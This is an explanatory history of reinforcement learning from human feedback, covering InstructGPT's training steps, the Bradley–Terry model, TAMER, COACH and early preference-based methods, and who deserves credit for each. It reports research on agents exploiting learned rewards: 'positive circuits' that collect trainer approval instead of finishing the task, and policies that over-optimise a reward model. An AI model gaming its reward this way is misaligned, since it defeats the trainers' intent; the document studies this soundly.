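# Who gets credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback

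## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is, and what credit for it can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Researchers developed the method in simulated robotics and video games before it became famous in 2022 through two OpenAI systems, the instruction-following language model InstructGPT and the chatbot ChatGPT. Writers date its origin to 2008, 2011, 2017 or 2019, usually depending on which part of the method they consider essential.

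### Reward, policy and feedback

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can. The rule it uses to choose its next action is its policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates these terms with a thermostat that reads a room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy starts out close to random, but over many attempts it learns to heat a cold room and leave the heater off in a warm one. The sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory, and a short stretch of one is a segment or clip.

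The thermostat is an easy case because anyone can write its reward in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, gives the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A robot trained on a rough approximation often scores well on it but does the task badly.

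Evaluative feedback is the obvious substitute. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done, perhaps by pressing a button. But Christiano and colleagues had in mind systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could feasibly judge. A reward model avoids this problem by standing in for people during training. It is a function, fitted to a limited number of human judgements, that predicts how well people would rate a piece of behaviour.

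### The three steps

The version that became standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. Such a model is more likely to continue a text than to answer a question. Lambert notes that if the text asks for the capital of France, the model might continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

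The first step trains the model to imitate good answers. People write these answers to a sample of prompts, and developers fine-tune the model on them, continuing its training on this small, chosen set. The fine-tuned model already behaves like an assistant and serves as the starting policy.

Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed people four to nine answers at a time, which is efficient because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers then turn a copy of the fine-tuned model into a reward model. They remove its last layer so that it can output a single number instead of a next word, and adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers.

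In the last step, the fine-tuned model writes answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). People don't judge individual answers at this stage. The language model is now the policy, and a trajectory is only one prompt and one answer.

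A reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that pursues it too hard will find answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a cost, the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to where it started. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training tries to raise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β × log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, its score falls by about 2.3β.

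Developers can repeat the second and third steps, using new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Lambert describes RLHF today as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

### From comparisons to scores

A ranking contains no scores, and reinforcement learning needs one. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every item has a hidden score and that people's choices reflect the scores imperfectly. If item A has score a and item B has score b, then

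P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

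To train a reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, starting from people's choices to find the scores. They adjust the model to make those choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each one. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a choice that the model rated less probable changes the scores more. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fix it by setting the average score of the human-written answers to 0.

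The formula works equally well for robots and games. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted reward over each of two clips and use the totals as a and b.

### The parts that a claim to priority can rest on

The finished method combines at least six elements that were introduced at different times. One is the use of human judgement as the only source of reward. Some early systems added a person's approval to a reward that the task already supplied. Knox and Stone (2008), at the University of Texas at Austin, removed the task's own reward in *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") and defined behaviour as correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) apply the same condition in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which excludes methods in which human guidance only supplements a given objective.

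Learning a model of human judgement is a separate idea from learning from human feedback, because a person's signals can also feed directly into a learning algorithm. Charles Isbell and colleagues did this in 2001 with Cobot, a software agent in a text-based online world that received rewards from the people there. COACH, an algorithm that James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, also has no reward model. It treats each signal as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in the same state. TAMER does have a model, so a TAMER agent can continue after its trainer leaves. Kaufmann and colleagues add that developers can test a reward model on its own before using it to train a policy.

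Methods also differ in the form of the judgement. TAMER's trainers gave ratings, a positive or negative signal for what the agent had just done. In a comparison, a person judges only which of two behaviours is better, so no fixed scale is needed. This matters because people do not seem to keep to a fixed scale. Knox and Stone observe that trainers expect more as the agent improves, so the reward they give for the same behaviour changes. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning, the branch that works from comparisons or rankings, to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, Riad Akrour and colleagues and Weiwei Cheng and colleagues. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues published a method based on queries about pairs of trajectories.

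Deep neural networks are the fourth part. The reward model in the 2008 TAMER experiments was a weighted sum of features of a Tetris board. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model, so they could work on Atari games without hand-designed features. Garrett Warnell and colleagues published a deep version of TAMER about three months later.

Researchers later applied the method to language models. Unlike a robot's policy, which typically starts from nothing, a pretrained language model already writes fluent text, and the KL penalty is meant to preserve that ability. Ouyang and colleagues state that their method follows two earlier papers, one by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2019) on continuing text in a given style and on summaries, and one by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues (2020) on summaries.

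The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is newer than the methods it describes. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to papers by Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. Researchers still disagree about what it covers.

### Kinds of credit

Even for a single part of RLHF, the question of who invented it can mean several things. Often it means who first stated the idea in print, or who first built a system that worked by it, and these are not always the same person. Citations can also give too late a date. The first paper on TAMER appeared in August 2008, but Kaufmann and colleagues cite a later one, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, September 2009).

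Making an idea work at scale is a different achievement from originating it. Success at Tetris is weak evidence that a method can train a chatbot, and the people who scale it up may have to solve problems that the originators never met. Naming a method also brings credit, sometimes more than it deserves, because later readers search for the name. A paper can be first and still have no influence, because influence depends on who read whom. The evidence for influence is citations and later authors' accounts of what they adopted.

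Counterfactual credit is the hardest kind to establish. It depends on what would have happened, and when, if the person or group had not done the work. If three rivals were a year away from the same result, whoever got there first brought it forward by only a year, however good the paper was.

The history of science has many cases in which these kinds of credit go to different people, and the sociologist Robert Merton found one in his own subject. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) examined discoveries that several scientists make independently, which he called "multiples". They suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are looking at the problem. This hypothesis was itself a multiple. Francis Bacon had set down some of its ingredients about 350 years earlier, and Macaulay,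 Comte and Engels later came upon it too. But it became established in sociology only after a paper by Alfred Kroeber in 1917 and a list of about 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. Bacon has the best claim to priority, while Kroeber, Ogburn and Thomas have the best claim to influence, and Merton has the best claim to the short name.

Merton thought it a fallacy to conclude from a multiple, a discovery made independently by more than one scientist, that all the discoverers but one were superfluous. A finding can appear in print and go unnoticed until someone makes it again, and repetition improves the chance that other scientists will hear of it. He also held that a discovery is "inevitable" only under certain conditions, which nobody has specified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how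 many capable people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. In Merton's account, even a genius can eventually be replaced, but it takes a considerable number of lesser scientists.

Two groups arrived at reinforcement learning from comparisons in 2011, which is decent evidence that the method would have appeared without either of them. It is much weaker evidence about when anyone would have tried the method on a language model.

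| Date | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Isbell and colleagues, Cobot | Agent in an online text world learns from its users' rewards |
| August 2008 | Knox and Stone, TAMER | Agent models a trainer's approval and acts to obtain it |
| September 2009 | Knox and Stone, second TAMER paper | Lay users train agents in two domains |
| 2011 | Akrour and colleagues | Reinforcement learning from preferences between behaviours |
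| 2011 | Cheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning from preferences between actions |
| 2012 | Wilson and colleagues | Queries about pairs of trajectories |
| 2017 | MacGlashan and colleagues, COACH | Human feedback as an estimate of the advantage |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Deep networks learn from comparisons of short clips |
| September 2017 | Warnell and colleagues | TAMER with deep networks |
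| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Human preferences train a language model to continue text and summarise |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Human comparisons train a language model to summarise |
| 2021 | Askell and colleagues | Early use of the term RLHF, in work on language assistants |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | The three-step method on a broad range of instructions |
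| November 2022 | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Public chatbot that uses the InstructGPT methods |

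## Human reward as the teaching signal in TAMER and COACH

Researchers let people reward learning agents several years before TAMER. Isbell and colleagues' Cobot acted on its own initiative among users of the online world LambdaMOO. Users could train it with explicit rewards, and it also treated gestures such as hugs as rewards. As Knox, Fasel and Stone note in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009), Cobot passed these rewards straight to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and built no model of them. It therefore depended on people continuing to respond, but they responded less over time, even though Cobot was learning what they liked.

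In 2006 Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total future reward for each action in each situation. Its reward was the trainer's reward plus a reward from the task, so somebody still had to write the task reward. A table also has no useful estimates for situations the agent has not met. This is tolerable in a small kitchen but not in Tetris, which has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states on a standard board.

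Thomaz and Breazeal also found that most trainers rewarded what they expected the agent to do next. When people could attach a reward to a particular object, 15 of 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that the agent had not yet touched. The algorithm, however, applied the praise to what the agent had just done.

TAMER has a direct link to Cobot through Peter Stone, who co-wrote the 2001 Cobot paper with four others. For TAMER, he and Bradley Knox dropped the task's reward and the table, and had the agent learn to predict its trainer's reward instead.

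### How TAMER works

The trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval, and repeated presses strengthen the signal. Pressing neither key does not count as a signal of zero, since the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

Every signal arrives a little late, so the agent has to work out which action it was about. In Tetris this is easy, because the agent places less than one piece a second and the trainer has time to judge each placement. For faster tasks, Knox and Stone used psychologists' measurements of human reaction times to estimate how likely each length of delay is. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

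credit for an action = P(t₁ < delay < t₂)

Here the action began t₂ seconds before the signal and ended t₁ seconds before it. In the driving task that Knox and Stone used, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it was too recent for anyone to have reacted to it. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

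The agent then adjusts its prediction of the trainer's reward. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples: the action and its situation are the example, and the trainer's signal is the label. If the agent kept a separate prediction for each action, the adjustment would be

new prediction = old prediction + α × (signal − old prediction)

where α, the step size, sets how far one signal moves the prediction. TAMER's actual predictor was a weighted sum of features, so a signal about one action also changed the predictions for similar ones. Knox and Stone wanted recent signals to count for more, because they suspected that trainers' standards change.

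Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without considering anything that might follow. In reinforcement learning terms, TAMER has a discount factor of 0. The discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future.

A robot at a junction can go left or right, and its trainer wants it to go left. Both predictions start at 0, and α is 0.5. The robot happens to go right and the trainer signals −1, so the prediction for right falls to −0.5. Left now has the higher prediction, so the robot goes left. The trainer signals +1, and the prediction for left rises to 0.5. A second +1 raises it to 0.75. The robot has tried both actions without a special rule for exploring, because the trainer's disapproval of right made left the best choice.

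Suppose going right would also earn the robot a reward of 5 two steps later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would value going right at −0.5 + 0.9² × 5, or 3.55, and go right, but a TAMER agent would still go left.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained the Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. The agent chose where each piece should land. It calculated what the board would look like after every possible placement and described the change with 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

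| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than anything else in the table, but the best program eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that small, steady updates work poorly in Tetris, or that a weighted sum of features can describe a good policy but not a trainer's approval. TAMER's average came from each trainer's third attempt, after two practice runs.

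The 2009 paper added Mountain Car, in which a car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. Nineteen people trained agents for it, again after a practice run. For a fairer comparison this time, Knox and Stone ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), with the same kind of features. They tuned one version for its results after three episodes, or attempts at the hill, and another for its results after twenty. On average, TAMER agents beat the first version throughout, but they beat the second only for the first five episodes and then did about as well. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the second version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

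These experiments support the modest claim that a person without technical training could teach an agent a passable policy within minutes, in small tasks for which researchers had already chosen good features. In both tasks, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for a high score on the task's existing reward, so that they could measure performance. They did not test TAMER on a task for which nobody could write a reward, although they named such tasks as a reason for building it.

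### Why the agent ignored the future

A discount factor of 0 would work very badly in most reinforcement learning. In checkers, where the only reward may come at the end of the game, the agent would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Knox and colleagues argued that a human trainer removes this difficulty. A trainer may disapprove of a move because it will lead to defeat ten turns later, even if it loses no pieces now. The trainer's feedback already accounts for distant consequences, so the agent does not need to add up future feedback as well.

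The drawback is that the trainer has to judge behaviour step by step, which Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) call micromanaging. A trainer can teach a TAMER agent which way to turn at each corner, but cannot reward it only for arriving and leave it to find the route.

Knox and Stone later tested whether an agent could do better by looking further ahead. Discount factors below 0.9 are rare in reinforcement learning, but all the earlier projects they examined had used lower values than is usual, including 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen agent. None of the researchers had explained why. Knox and Stone thought it was because people are generous with reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they added up the signals from 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts.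 Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

This generosity is harmless to an agent that considers only the next signal. But an agent that adds up future reward may find a loop that earns more approval than disapproval, and repeating it forever can be worth more than finishing the task. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. If it earns 0.5 per step, its total value is 0.5 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.7, the total is about 1.7, and a modest reward for reaching the goal outweighs it. The total rises to 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, it is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it.

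They first published the finding in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). In one experiment, they trained new agents to maximise the reward predicted by the 19 predictors of human reward from the Mountain Car study, using different discount factors. All 19 predictors led to the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. The failing agents still collected more predicted reward than the successful ones.

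People in that experiment had trained agents that looked only at the next signal, and they might have trained a far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone also recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, with the discount factor set beforehand to one of five values. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives the share of trainers who created at least one positive circuit as 66.7%, while the 2014 article gives it as 86.6%.

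The 2013 paper also reported a remedy. An episode normally ends at the goal, after which the agent can receive no more reward. Knox and Stone instead sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, so it could keep receiving reward. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learned to predict human reward as TAMER does, then used a planning method called value iteration to find the behaviour with the most predicted reward in the long run. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers taught the robot to reach the water five times within 300 steps.

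Knox and Stone started each of those 19 robots from ten different squares off the usual path, and 18 reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found another route, while no robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did. The advantage of treating human signals as a reward to pursue over time is that an agent that has learned its trainer's goal can find behaviour the trainer never demonstrated or approved.

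VI-TAMER needed a complete map of the maze and updated its estimate for every square about 40 times per step. No agent can do that in a large world, so Knox and Stone tried a version that concentrated its updates on squares near the robot. The median number of steps before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. The likely reason was again that trainers were generous with praise, which raised the values of nearby squares while distant ones kept their initial value of 0, so the robot stayed where it was.

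### COACH and feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER predicts a trainer's reaction from the situation and the action, but doesn't take into account how well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this omission matters because people judge an action against what they have come to expect.

They tested this with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. Participants recruited online rated every step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise). The dog was not learning. In its first two walks it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it always behaved passably. All participants therefore saw the same first step of the third walk, and only their expectations differed.

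Trainers who had seen a bad dog gave that step an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen a passable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. The first group differed clearly from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. This experiment covered only one step in one simple task, but tiredness cannot explain why people at the same stage of the task disagreed about whether the step deserved praise or punishment.

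Knox and colleagues had already proposed this idea in 2009, with the example of a dog learning to touch a circle on a wall. Its owner at first praises it for approaching the wall, and later only for touching it. Knox and colleagues also cited the dwindling feedback given to Cobot as evidence, but they concluded only that TAMER's predictor should favour recent signals. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the effect experimentally and built an algorithm around it.

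The algorithm is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic method has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic's verdict is an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total to expect from following the policy as it stands. If a person's feedback already behaves like an advantage, the program doesn't need a critic. COACH puts the feedback f in its place and changes the policy's parameters θ by

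Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops the policy from favouring an action merely because it already chooses it often.

Suppose a good action is worth 10 and the only alternative is worth 0. A learner that chooses the good action 20% of the time can expect 2 on average, so the good action has an advantage of 8. When the learner chooses it half the time, the advantage is 5. At 90% it is 1, and at 100% it is 0. A trainer who follows this pattern praises the first successes warmly and gradually stops. The learner keeps choosing the good action because feedback of 0 does not change its behavior.

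A mediocre action can even go from earning praise to earning punishment as the learner improves. A third action worth 6 is an improvement of 6 for a learner that always takes the worthless action, but a step down of 4 once the learner always takes the best one. The dog's trainers showed this pattern.

When a trainer's praise fades, TAMER can stop choosing an action the trainer still approves of. Suppose it predicts a reward of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The agent stays still, and the trainer, now used to this, gives a mild +1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls to 2.5, so the agent moves forward next time. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in a wheeled robot called TurtleBot. They first rewarded it many times for staying near a ball, and later only once. In COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action, however small.

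They also taught the robot five behaviours with each algorithm. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that built on earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. This is weaker evidence than the dog experiment, because the only trainer was one of the authors and used methods that suited COACH.

The "convergent" in COACH's name also needs qualification. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH reaches a policy that no small change would improve, provided people give feedback in the right form. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined three forms of feedback that trainers might plausibly give, including advantages, and found that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three. They proposed a variant,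 E-COACH, and proved it converges for each. Michael Littman co-wrote both papers.

MacGlashan and colleagues published COACH in January 2017, more than eight years after TAMER first appeared in August 2008. Histories of RLHF sometimes still present COACH as an early relative of TAMER, and Lambert dates it "concurrently or soon after". Christiano and colleagues published their work on preferences only five months after COACH. They cite it, but they could not have taken their reward model from it, because COACH does not have one.

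The acronym COACH also causes confusion because Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar used it for a different algorithm, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Its trainer indicates which way to change an action, for instance that the agent should have pushed harder or less hard, rather than how good the action was. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that this algorithm learns a policy directly from the corrections. It also has a model of human feedback, but the model predicts corrections rather than scoring behaviour, and the algorithm uses these predictions only to decide how large each change to the policy should be.

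### Deep TAMER

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum of hand-designed features with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from the pixels of a video game. Stone was again a co-author. The paper came out in September 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2018.

A deep network normally needs far more examples than one person can provide. To reduce this problem, Warnell and colleagues used images from random play to teach part of the network to compress the screen into 100 numbers before any human training began. They also stored every feedback signal and reused it many times, whereas TAMER had learned from each signal only once.

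They tested the method on Atari Bowling, which was hard for the leading algorithms of the time. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after fifteen. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same pixels, nor did two deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same 15 minutes.

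Bowling suits this kind of training because a throw has an obvious result within seconds, and a person can judge it without being able to repeat it. Warnell and colleagues tested no other game. They wrote that their method, unlike that of Christiano and colleagues, worked without a simulator running in the background and could run on an ordinary laptop, whereas the preference method needed about ten million simulated steps. But the preference method came earlier, so the TAMER line of work was not the first to use deep networks with human feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) later extended TAMER by combining human feedback with rewards from the task, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gave COACH a deep network and tested it in Minecraft.

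### Whether TAMER had a reward model

TAMER's creators described it in a way that counts against calling it the first RLHF. In 2008 Knox and Stone wrote that their algorithm "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm" in the sense used by the field's standard textbook. The hardest part of reinforcement learning is that the agent has to work out which of its actions led to a reward much later, and TAMER leaves that to the trainer. By 2014 Knox and Stone were describing the way TAMER chooses actions as equivalent to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second makes TAMER a special case that omits the problem of delayed reward.

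There is a similar disagreement about what TAMER learns. Christiano and colleagues describe it as learning a reward function, which would mean the 2008 paper already contained the central component of RLHF, a reward model that any reinforcement learning algorithm could maximise. But this reading also makes TAMER's own agent look badly designed. If people's signals are ordinary rewards, a trainer could wait to praise the robot until it reaches the water, and an agent that considers only the next step's reward would have no reason to set off.

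Kaufmann and colleagues read the trainer's signals in TAMER as samples of the optimal action value, meaning the total reward to expect from an action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. This explains why the agent only has to pick the action with the highest predicted value. It also weakens TAMER's claim to priority, because no reinforcement learning is needed once a model can predict these values. Using the predicted value as a reward would count future rewards twice, since praise for a step towards the water already includes the value of getting there.

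A reward function and an optimal action-value function are identical when the discount factor γ is 0, because an action's optimal value is its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available afterwards. Knox and Stone make this point, and MacGlashan and colleagues give both readings within a few sentences of each other. The functions differ only when γ is above 0. When Knox and Stone raised it for the 19 Mountain Car predictors, the predictors worked well as action values but failed as rewards, which favours Kaufmann and colleagues' reading. The dog experiment counts against both readings, because people's feedback changed as the learner improved, whereas a reward function and an optimal action value would have stayed the same.

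The distinction between reward and value matters less for a language model than for a robot. InstructGPT's reward model scores a complete answer to a prompt, and nothing follows that answer. If the whole answer counts as one action, its reward and value are the same number, as in TAMER. The more important difference is how the systems use the score. A TAMER agent playing Tetris can choose well without a trained policy because it can compare every possible action, at most a few dozen placements. A language model cannot compare every possible answer, so developers have to train a policy that tends to produce good ones.

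TAMER has a strong claim to have introduced one part of RLHF in 2008, the use of a learned predictor of human judgement as the agent's only objective. Its claim to RLHF as a whole is weak. Cobot had learned by reinforcement from people's rewards seven years earlier, and Knox and Stone did not publish their work on running reinforcement learning on such a predictor until 2012, a year after the first papers on learning from preferences.

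Later descriptions often merge these stages. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explicitly restates TAMER as a method that learns a model of human reward and then a value function from it, which is how VI-TAMER works. Lambert writes that TAMER's reward model was used to learn the policy, but the 2008 version simply chose the action with the highest predicted reward.

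## Learning from comparisons of behaviour before 2017

TAMER and COACH relied on trainers to give a number, even if only +1 or −1. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers in France, Germany and the United States developed an alternative in which a person only has to pick the better of two behaviours.

### Why researchers turned to comparisons

Designers of numerical rewards have to make choices that are hard to defend. Several of these researchers tested their methods on a simulated cancer treatment, in which a program chooses drug doses. The designer has to decide how many points to deduct when a patient dies. Suppose a higher dose earns 2 points by shrinking the tumour but raises the risk of death by 3 percentage points. If the deduction is 50 points, the extra risk lowers the score by 1.5 points on average, so the program gives the higher dose. If the deduction is 100 points, the extra risk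 lowers the score by 3 points on average, so the program gives the lower dose. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, complain that researchers often set such numbers arbitrarily, to meet the needs of their algorithms. A doctor who could not choose between 50 and 100 can still say that a living patient with a large tumour has done better than a dead one.

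Ratings have a similar problem. A score from 1 to 10 contains more information than a comparison, but Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that it is unclear whether people can convey the extra information reliably.

Another option was to learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and a program infers the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. This requires an expert who can do the task, but Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at Université Paris-Sud, were working on swarms of small robots. A person can't easily take the place of one robot in a swarm, and may not know what each robot should do to make the whole swarm succeed. But the person can watch two attempts and say which went better.

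Wirth and colleagues define preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) as learning a policy that agrees as far as possible with an expert's preferences, which can be between states, actions or trajectories. Comparing two actions is hard for the expert, who has to foresee where each will lead. Whole trajectories are easier to compare because the expert can see the results, but the algorithm then has to work out which steps made one trajectory better.

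The survey distinguishes three ways to get from preferences to a policy. An algorithm can search for the policy directly. It can learn a preference model, which predicts which of two options the expert would choose. Or it can learn a utility function, which scores every behaviour, and then search for behaviour that scores well. Three groups published early methods in 2011 and 2012, each using a different one of these approaches. Akrour and Johannes Fürnkranz are among the survey's four authors, so it partly describes their own work.

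### Ranking the actions in a state

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) learned a preference model in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. They started from an existing algorithm that tries each available action in a sample of states, trains a classifier to recognise the best one, and repeats the process with the improved policy. They replaced the classifier with a method that learns to rank all the actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the full framework in their 2012 paper.

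Each round starts with a policy and a sample of states. In each state, the program tries every action several times, each time following the current policy for the rest of the run. A judge compares the resulting runs, and these comparisons are used to rank the actions that started them. The program then trains a small classifier for each pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state. The next policy picks the action that wins the most of these pairwise predictions.

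In their version of the cancer problem, the program chose among four doses at each of six steps. It compared every pair of doses, which took six comparisons in each state, and a dose that won all three of its comparisons was certain to be chosen. The comparisons came from simulated outcomes, with no person judging them. This was practical for a simulation, but a person would soon have tired of it. With 100 sampled states, one round would need 600 judgements, and the next would need a new set because the actions' consequences depend on the policy that follows them. Cheng and colleagues presented two case studies to illustrate the method's advantages, but they were testing whether rankings were useful for learning and did not try to save a judge's time.

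The method never scores a behaviour, so it has no reward model. Among modern techniques, it is probably most similar to direct preference optimization (2023), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Akrour (2024) groups the two methods in the lecture slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*.

### Inferring the policy from short runs

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University tried to infer the policy itself in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). An expert sees short runs of two policies that start from the same state, and picks one. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that looks more like it.

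The program begins with a probability distribution over possible policies. After each answer, it raises the probability of policies that would have behaved more like the chosen run and lowers the probability of the others. If d₁ is the average distance between run 1 and what a policy would have done, and d₂ is the same for run 2, then the chance that an expert with that policy in mind picks run 1 is

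P(run 1 preferred) = Φ( (d₂ − d₁) / (√2 × σ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and σ measures how often the expert errs. If the two distances are equal, the chance is 50%. If run 1 is closer by 1 unit and σ is 1, the chance is 76%. The Bradley–Terry model has almost the same shape, but it compares scores rather than distances from a target.

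Wilson and colleagues also had the program choose its questions, using one of two rules. The first favoured pairs of policies that would behave very differently, since an answer would count strongly against one of them. Under the second, the program estimated how much each possible question would change the probabilities and asked the one that would change them most.

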